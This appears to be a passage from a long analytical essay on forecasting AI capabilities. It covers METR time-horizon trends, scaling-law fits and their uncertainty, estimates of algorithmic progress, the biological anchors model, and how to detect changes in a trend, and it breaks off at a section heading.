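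Newer versions of the model have the same sensitivity. They use d = 1 − α and measure growth against "effective compute" (computing power combined with better algorithms) instead of calendar time. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from its default of 0.92 to 1, which means no acceleration, moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. According to METR, varying d alone across plausible values puts the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

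### Whether to expect acceleration

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in a post that forecasters should give superexponential fits no more than about 5% of their weight. He thought growth was fairly likely to accelerate eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, but argued that the measurements contain almost no information about that acceleration.

METR's recent trend was steeper than its long-run trend, and Hilton thought the cause was simple and temporary. Developers had begun training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. Spending on this started low, so it could grow very fast until it was comparable to the rest of the training budget, and then its growth would have to slow. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and expects the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A new technique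 might cause another burst, but the shape of the current one doesn't show how often that happens.

He also gave a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. Doubling the length of a task halves how often a model gets feedback in training, so the longer task should take about twice as much compute to learn. If compute grows exponentially, horizons should too.

Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the data but disagreed about skills. He found it very unintuitive that going from one million years to ten million should take as much effective compute as going from one hour to ten. Someone who can make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any new abilities to continue. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* applies the same idea to shorter horizons: once AI systems can do weeks of real work, slight modifications might let them do years of it.

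METR also made a more formal argument in its original paper. An AI that can complete every task human experts can, however long, with a success rate of at least 80% has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon must reach infinity by a finite date, which an exponential curve cannot do.

Hilton objected that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If an AI succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, and a ten-million-year task is just ten of those in a row, it succeeds at about 90% of the longer tasks and its 80% horizon is finite, at 22 million years. Lifland called this his main reason for leaning against an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project later argued that the success rate might level off above 80% or even rise with task length, because its definition gives an AI more time and compute for longer tasks.

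Even if the argument for an infinite horizon is sound, it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Exponential growth that continues until 2040 and then accelerates sharply is as consistent with the argument as growth that began to accelerate in 2024. AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end, though it considers this less likely.

Later measurements have not settled the dispute. On the AI 2027 curve, the doubling time falls by α months every month, so it should have fallen from 4.5 months in April 2025 to 2.6 months by November 2026, even without help from AI researchers. Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months. The comparison is rough, because their figure is for 50% horizons and is an average over some period. Their estimate suggests less acceleration than the AI 2027 curve predicts, but shows no sign of the slowdown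 that Hilton expected.

In a later post, Hilton described another reason for doubt, this time from mathematics. He quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had noticed that the problems AI could solve took a human mathematician about ten times longer each year, rising from five seconds for grade-school problems to one minute, ten minutes, and then about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. At that rate, Brown expected AI to solve 15-hour problems in 2026 and thought it might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2028, but it solved one in 2026. Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming a break from this trend would be substantial evidence against his earlier argument, especially its assumption that the time a problem takes humans and the difficulty of training AI to solve it rise together.

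He listed reasons for caution. AI companies announce the problems their models solve, and those may be unusually easy for AI. A fair comparison would also have to hold the success rate and computing power constant. One commenter pointed out that Epoch AI's mathematics index showed no obvious acceleration, and that at a fixed accuracy of about 83%, the earlier milestones came only months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025. If so, progress was faster from the beginning than Brown thought, which weakens the case that it has recently accelerated.

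### What has to come from outside the data

The choice of curve matters much less for short forecasts. Over one year, uncertainty about the present horizon and doubling time usually affects the forecast as much as the choice between an exponential and a mildly accelerating curve. Beyond two or three years, curvature has the largest effect, and the forecaster needs a reason for choosing it other than how well the curve fits past data.

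A case for a plateau needs to identify an input that will run short and estimate when. Hilton's argument about reinforcement learning takes this form, and someone with access to developers' budgets could check reinforcement learning's share of compute. An S-curve fitted to the horizons alone gives a ceiling but doesn't explain what would cause it. titotal found the same problem in another part of the AI 2027 work, where the authors extrapolated scores on METR's RE-Bench tasks. An unconstrained S-curve implied that models had already almost reached the maximum score. The authors instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0, about a third above their estimate for the best human, which guaranteed that models would pass that human.

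To support a forecast of acceleration, a forecaster needs evidence about how much easier each doubling becomes, or about how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the second kind, basing the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates in November 2026 on an estimate of the current speed-up at one company.

Long horizons also need a definition. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager. None of METR's tasks involve working with a person over several exchanges, so its data can't be used to answer this. Without a definition, two forecasters can agree on a curve and a date and still expect different things to happen.

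Forecasts also depend on how benchmark results relate to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam also found that the gap was widening. If so, progress on real work follows a slower curve, and no fixed delay can correct the forecast.

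A forecaster can average over several curves instead of choosing one, but must then decide how to weight them. Moss's scores would give substantial weight to all four curves, including one that almost never reaches a month, so the forecast date depends mainly on how plausible the forecaster found each curve before looking at the data.

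## Forecasts from compute and scaling laws

A forecaster who cannot choose a curve from past results can look at what goes into AI models instead of when they come out. Training compute is the usual choice. It has grown exponentially for years, much as time horizons have, but its future is easier to investigate because companies plan budgets and data centers well ahead. The drawback is that a forecast from compute needs several estimates in a row:

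1. A projection gives the compute that developers will spend on their largest training runs each year.
2. A scaling law converts compute into loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).
3. A second fitted relationship converts loss into performance on tasks.
4. A threshold sets the performance that counts as the capability of interest.

The second link has by far the most data behind it, because anyone who trains a small model can measure its loss.

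### The Chinchilla equation

The most widely used scaling law dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers fitted the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited N and D because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the equation also shows how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model in the proportions they recommended and named it Chinchilla.

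Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. Working without the original data, they recovered the losses of 245 models from the colors of the dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the equation again:

| Parameter | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
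| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are too large to be chance, but the precision of the original fit is even stranger. In the equation, the best model size grows with compute as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gives 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide as theirs. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the original width would take 2,500 times as many models. That is about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

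One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that their program had averaged the errors over models instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best fit. To measure uncertainty, the team refitted the equation to resampled data, and the program stopped early each time. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the estimates looked more precise than they were.

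The faulty fit also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team had used 20, based on their two other methods. The refit is consistent with 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla advice remains valid under various changes to the analysis. So the form of the equation still applies, even though its published intervals were badly wrong.

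An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, did worse. In it, the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, compared with C^0.50 in the Chinchilla work. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 29 times as large under Kaplan's law and 10 times as large under Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan's team not counting some parameters while working with small models.

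Two equations that fit much the same data well can give increasingly different predictions when extrapolated. For Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations, the original equation predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data, they predict 1.75 and 1.85. At that scale, the refit's reducible loss is only 0.03, which is no more than the standard error of E.

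Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, provided researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They saw no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 settings at each model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. They ran into the same limit when extrapolating, because independent fits that agreed near the data gave very different values of E and so disagreed about much larger models. In one comparison of two model designs, the fits predicted that the usually inferior design would eventually overtake the other if each had its own E, but not if they shared one.

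### How the errors multiply

If a developer increases model size and data together in the best proportion, the reducible part of the loss follows a power law:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

With the refitted parameters, reducible loss varies as compute to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. A forecaster who wants the compute needed for a given loss must invert this relation, so compute varies as reducible loss to the power −5.6. A 10% error in the reducible loss therefore throws off the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.7.

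Suppose a forecaster starts from Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 and thinks that models will manage some task once their loss falls to 1.90. That takes about 36 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it arrives in 2.6 years. Now give each link a modest uncertainty:

| Link | Assumed standard error | Resulting error in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected compute | growth of 3.4 to 4.7 times a year | factor of 1.5 |
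| Compute to loss | 0.03 in E | factor of 2.8 |
| Loss to task | 0.02 in the loss required | factor of 4 |
| Threshold | unclear which score is good enough | factor of 3 |

The errors in the second and third rows are 1 or 2% of the loss. (The second is somewhat exaggerated, because it holds the exponents fixed, and a fit with a higher E usually has steeper ones.) If the four errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add:

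√[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2.8)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 3)²] ≈ 2.1

That is a factor of 8 in compute for one standard error, and a factor of 60 in either direction for a 95% interval. If compute grows fourfold per year, a factor of 60 takes three years. The forecast is therefore 2.6 years, plus or minus 3, so the early end of the interval is already in the past.

Even if the forecaster could complete the 600,000 training runs and learn E exactly, the interval would shrink only from 3.0 to 2.6 years either side. More runs would help the forecaster estimate the loss at a given compute more precisely, but not the loss at which a model becomes able to do the task, or which score would be good enough. For that, the forecaster needs models with both known compute and measured ability, and Costa's audit found only seven with a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

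### From loss to tasks

In the best case, performance on a task follows a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this happens on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

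The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one set of training data looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing that text, which gives them another free choice.

The 39% depends on how researchers run the experiments as well as on the tasks themselves. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, three showed different trends in each. One, a yes-or-no reading test called BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Better experiments might therefore reveal predictable trends in some of the other 28 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge this and limit their claim to current practice.

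Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, gave the most direct answer. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curves to the smaller training runs and predicted the results of the larger ones. The direct equation's predictions were off by 2.0% on average. Predicting the loss first, and then Q from the loss, gave errors of 6.4% to 6.7%, which they attribute to errors from the first step growing in the second.

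They also tried a more flexible direct curve, with six parameters instead of two. It fitted the smaller runs more closely but predicted the larger ones less well, missing by 2.7%, which is a mild case of overfitting. In another of their comparisons, covering all twelve benchmarks, the two curves had similar errors of 4.7% and 5.0%.

These results show that task performance can be predicted a short way beyond the fitted runs. The largest runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the runs used for the fit, which is about 16 months of growth at fourfold a year. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and left out runs that scored close to chance. When they trained models on web text alone, the scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. A forecaster predicting when AI will first do a task it cannot yet do has no above-chance runs to fit.

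Work from 2026 mostly refines these findings. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) agrees with Lourie, Hu and Cho that no simple family of curves fits every task, and trains a neural network to make the predictions instead. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that most methods need a family of models trained at different sizes, which a developer with a new design does not have. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper still describes task-level scaling laws as unreliable. It accepts evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities when trained on the same data, but developers keep changing their data.

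Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the relationship between compute and benchmark scores holds over time. They collected results for thousands of publicly available models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. They then checked whether 98% of the next quarter's models stayed within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the limit kept rising as developers got better scores from the same compute. The test covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also used, so it shows that the relationship was stable over a few months but not that it extends to larger models.

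### Separating better methods from more compute

The rising limit in mathematics is an example of algorithmic progress. Forecasters usually include algorithmic progress in effective compute as an efficiency factor, which triples if a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations. The term is a little misleading because it also covers better training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the gains.

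Ho and colleagues, who built the capability index, write capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b rises as methods improve. If log(compute) grows by g a year and b by r, capability grows by kg + r a year. A chart of capability over time shows only this sum, and many combinations of k and r give the same total. Models with unusually high or low compute for their date could separate the two, as a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out, but they are scarce.

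Standard regression theory gives the cost. If ρ is the correlation between log(compute) and date, the standard error of k is larger by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between compute and date, the standard error of k is 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, so 100 models give about as much information about k as 10 would without the correlation.

Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating k within families of models that share a training recipe. That leaves few families, and their 95% intervals for progress run from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50 per year, depending on the family.

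Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be biased if the companies with the best methods have the most compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the usual estimates are then too low, because they attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute. If companies with better methods use less compute, the estimates are too high. Epoch AI accepts that, because of this bias, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of its best-known estimates.

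*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or growth of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Epoch AI now reports a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same study with updated data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead draws lines through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

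| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | — |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

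Some such estimates rest on trend lines fitted to very few points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that change over a year gives a 5¹²-fold gain in compute efficiency, or about 244 million times. That figure is obviously absurd, but a less extreme error from equally little data would be harder to spot.

The range in the table can shift forecast dates by years. If actual compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute takes 6.6 years to grow a millionfold if efficiency doubles each year, but 2.6 years if efficiency grows 50-fold each year.

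Algorithmic progress may not even have a single rate to estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without recent innovations. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, but the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with scale. In their tests, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

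Gundlach and colleagues extend those curves and attribute 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale, to the switch to transformers and the move from Kaplan's ratio of model size to training data to Chinchilla's. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions concern 10²³.

If they are right, part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress is a side effect of growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same results to calculate the size of this effect. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. A forecaster who projects slower growth in compute but keeps algorithmic progress at its old rate would therefore overestimate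 future progress.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is the best-known forecast from compute. It compared the compute available for training directly with several guesses, based on biology, of how much AI would need to match people, without first predicting loss or task performance. Most of these guesses started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI had to learn. The most extreme counted the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history.

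The model had four main parts: the compute required with 2020 methods, the rate of algorithmic progress, the price of compute and the amount developers would spend. Its median date was in the early 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox to compare the inputs to Cotra's model with what happened. The figures for spending and prices were close, but the model had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which the model put at about 1.3 times a year instead of 3. On a logarithmic scale, this error explains roughly three quarters of the shortfall. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which the model left out.

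An error in a growth rate compounds. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

The faulty input rested mainly on six data points from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. Each was an image-recognition model from 2012 to 2019, and the study measured how much compute it needed to match AlexNet, the landmark 2012 model. The requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on AI in general. The rate would have been far too low even without that adjustment.

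Matching AlexNet was also an easy target by 2019. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that choosing a harder or easier target can change this kind of estimate about tenfold. Cotra acknowledged the weakness, writing that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

The model's larger failure was its stated uncertainty, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had objected that the model used fixed values instead of distributions for key inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. A distribution for the rate of algorithmic progress that included 3 times a year would have put much more probability on early dates.

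Critics at the time mostly attacked the biological guesses, which turned out to matter less because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out and dropping them hardly moves the median. A later objection, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, seems more serious. Cotra had estimated that 2020 methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing solar panels with leaves and dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But if methods become 3 times more efficient each year, they improve by more than nine orders of magnitude over 20 years, so the estimate could have been right only briefly.

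Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model had a median of 2043, but it gives 2030 when Crox puts in the measured growth rates, a result Alexander finds somewhat encouraging. The inputs therefore explain most of the gap between the old forecast and current opinion. The 2030 date itself remains unverified, because the event has not happened and the threshold is still a guess. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s and want independent teams to challenge those models' assumptions.

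### The case for using inputs

Despite this record, a trend line has two limitations that a forecast from inputs can avoid. First, it needs past scores above zero. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI already does passably and fails for those it cannot do at all. He prefers to reason from resources. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30, and the largest training runs had passed that figure by about 2023. In his view, AI lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

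To estimate the probability of finding one, Erdil assumes the search will take somewhere between the compute already spent (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, so the chance is up to 20%. He halves it for model uncertainty, then argues that the true figure should be higher. The calculation avoids fitting a curve to a few points, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed range.

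The other limitation is that a line through dates continues at the same rate whatever happens to investment. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this case. They assume that time horizons depend on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Since horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, they derive that

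growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

They then use OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast date for month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and delays it by seven years at 80% success. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the doublings come after the slowdown. A time trend fitted in 2025 gives the same dates with or without the spending projection.

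The evidence for the equation's constant c is limited. Two quantities that both grow exponentially always have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the methods stay the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 estimates, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not consider this decisive. The model also assumes that compute, not researchers, limits progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own development through better software alone.

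More recent results are harder to reconcile with the equation. Epoch AI observed in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, reported in November 2026, is about half the seven months it was when Whitfill and colleagues estimated c. For c to have stayed the same, total compute for research and training would have to be growing about twice as fast as it did before 2025.

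## When the process behind the trend changes

If compute did not speed up that much, the link between compute and time horizons has changed. That would be a regime change, which differs from overfitting because it can ruin a forecast even if the forecaster estimated the old relationship correctly.

An overfitted slope is wrong from the start because it partly reflects noise, but more data from the same process brings it closer to the true slope. After a regime change, the true slope is different, even if the old estimate was right. More data from before the change then makes the forecast worse by narrowing the confidence interval around a slope that no longer applies. Leaving out old cases one at a time can reveal overfitting, but no test on old cases can reveal a later change. Both problems first appear as a large error on a new case from a model that fitted the past well.

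### Voters who judge the economy by party

Economy-based election models assume that voters notice how the economy is doing and reward or punish the president's party for it. Morris, in *Don't pay attention to election forecasting models based only on economics*, argues that many voters now judge the economy by whether they approve of the party in power. If so, economic growth changes fewer votes than it once did, and an equation fitted to elections since the 1950s would give it too much weight.

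Rachel Bitecofer, a political scientist and Democratic strategist, makes a similar case in Marketplace's *It's getting harder to predict the economy's effect on presidential elections*. She says economic indicators used to predict the vote very reliably, but polarization has replaced them as the main predictor. She thinks an economic collapse would still move votes, but that ordinary growth in a stable economy would not. In the same article, Abramowitz said he would not attempt a forecast for 2024, though he later published one.

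It is hard to tell whether the relationship changed or was always weak. In Morris's example, the financial firm Moody's Analytics predicted that Hillary Clinton would win 326 electoral votes in 2016, but she won 232. Morris considers three explanations: the economy matters less than it did, models based only on the economy were never very good, or Donald Trump was an unusual candidate, which Morris doubts. The second explanation has some support, because economics-only models had the second-largest historical error of any method in PollyVote's records.

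Sixteen elections are hardly enough to distinguish the first two explanations. Hibbs's growth line, fitted to all 16, has a slope of 3.06 with a standard error of about 0.7. If the first eight and last eight elections are fitted separately, each slope has a standard error of about 1.0, and the difference between the slopes has a standard error of about 1.4. Even if polarization had halved the effect of growth, the drop of 1.5 would be only about one standard error.

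Michael Lewis-Beck, whose model has picked the winner in 15 of 18 elections, told Marketplace that someone always says the economy won't matter, but it has mattered in every election this millennium. He also said that forecasters can adjust their models for polarization. Fundamentals models had small average errors in 2016 and 2020, which partly supports him. But polarized voters also keep results near 50%, so a model that always predicts close to 50% will do well whether or not growth matters.

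If a model adjusts for polarization by letting the effect of growth differ between eras, it needs at least one more coefficient, and only a few recent elections can be used to estimate it. A forecaster who responds to a regime change therefore has less relevant data and a greater risk of overfitting.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such breaks, now called the Lucas critique. Economists had noticed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, and some concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that relationships like this depend on what people expect. Once workers and firms see that a government intends to keep inflation high, they raise wages and prices in advance, so unemployment goes back up and the inflation remains. A regression on the old data may have described the past accurately,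 but the new policy changed the behavior that produced the data. The critique applies to AI trends because they also result from decisions. Companies choose how much compute to buy and which abilities to train, and they can change those choices quickly.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original paper of March 2025 estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. On its tasks, *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 models alone. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

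In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They did so because of the new METR trend, the results of newly tested models and their own further analysis. Along with some other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

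Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the new tasks. The tasks behind the original estimate mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. Costa estimates that the switch alone could explain a fall in the doubling time from seven months to 5.8, but not to four.

Estimating the doubling time from the best models at two dates gives results that vary widely with the dates chosen. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November. That is 1.2 doublings in nine months, which looks like a return to the old trend or slower growth. But Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of under five hours, and starting from that model gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. The tasks also changed between these measurements.

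### Epoch AI's evidence for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend using four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

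Epoch AI used repeated hindcasts to compare the curves. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released before a certain date, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff date. The earliest fits used only four or five models.

On three of the four measures, progress sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two lines fit the data best overall, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI got similar results with four ways of selecting the data, but it could not give a precise growth rate because other accelerating curves also fit individual measures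 well.

As with Fair's hindcast, the analysts already knew what had happened. A forecaster in early 2024 would have needed to think of drawing a separate line for models that did not yet exist. The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted this with the same method.

Reinforcement learning probably caused the speed-up. It works well on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and the three measures that sped up are concentrated in those fields. But developers also began giving models more computing power while they answered questions, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects because the changes came within a few months of each other. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But it also has only about a year of data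 from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

A forecaster can know a cause without knowing how large its effect will be. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could bring 8-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

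The forecast also depends on whether the speed-up is permanent. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case where horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. They end up about ten times as long as they would have been otherwise, and stay that far ahead. A forecaster would be wrong either to extend the faster slope or to go back to the old line, because horizons would now follow a line parallel to the old one but 3.4 doublings higher.

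### How many models it takes to confirm a break

The slope of a trend is the number of doublings per month. A seven-month doubling time has a slope of 0.14 and a four-month one has a slope of 0.25, so the gap is 0.11. To see whether the trend has switched from one to the other, a forecaster can fit a line to only the models released since the suspected break. If n models come out at intervals of δ months and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s doublings, the standard error of the slope is

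(s/δ) √[12/(n³ − n)]

With a scatter of half a doubling and one model every two months, the results are:

| New models | Months from first to last | Standard error of slope | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting the break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 8 | 14 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 79% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.03 | 3.9 | 97% |

The last column is for a standard test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The test usually misses a break that nearly doubles the rate of progress when there are only five models, but almost always detects it when there are ten. The error falls quickly because each new model both adds a data point and lengthens the record.

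Real cases are harder than the table implies, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope and that models deviate from the trend independently. If neighbouring models' deviations have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with ten models is about 1.4 times as large, and the gap falls from 3.9 standard errors to 2.8. The forecaster also rarely knows when the break happened. Trying eight possible dates and keeping the most striking result is another specification search. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by eight is a simple correction, and it raises the gap needed from 2.0 standard errors to 2.7.

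Reacting too early means treating noise as a trend. If horizons are still doubling every seven months, about one in six sets of five new models will give a doubling time of 4.5 months or less by chance. A forecaster who believes a 4.5-month estimate will expect models to complete month-long tasks 23 months after Opus 4.5 instead of 36.

Waiting too long to update the trend can be just as harmful. Suppose horizons double every seven months for four years and then every four months for a year and a half. A single line fitted to the whole period gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, because most of the record comes from before the change. If the faster growth continues for two more years, actual horizons will be about nine times as long as the line predicts.

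A forecaster can avoid both extremes by giving each trend a probability. Someone who starts with a 10% probability that the trend has switched to a four-month doubling time, then sees five models whose slope matches it exactly, should raise that probability to about 22%. After ten such models, it should be above 99%. Cotra made a less formal compromise in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up.

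### METR's assessment of Anthropic

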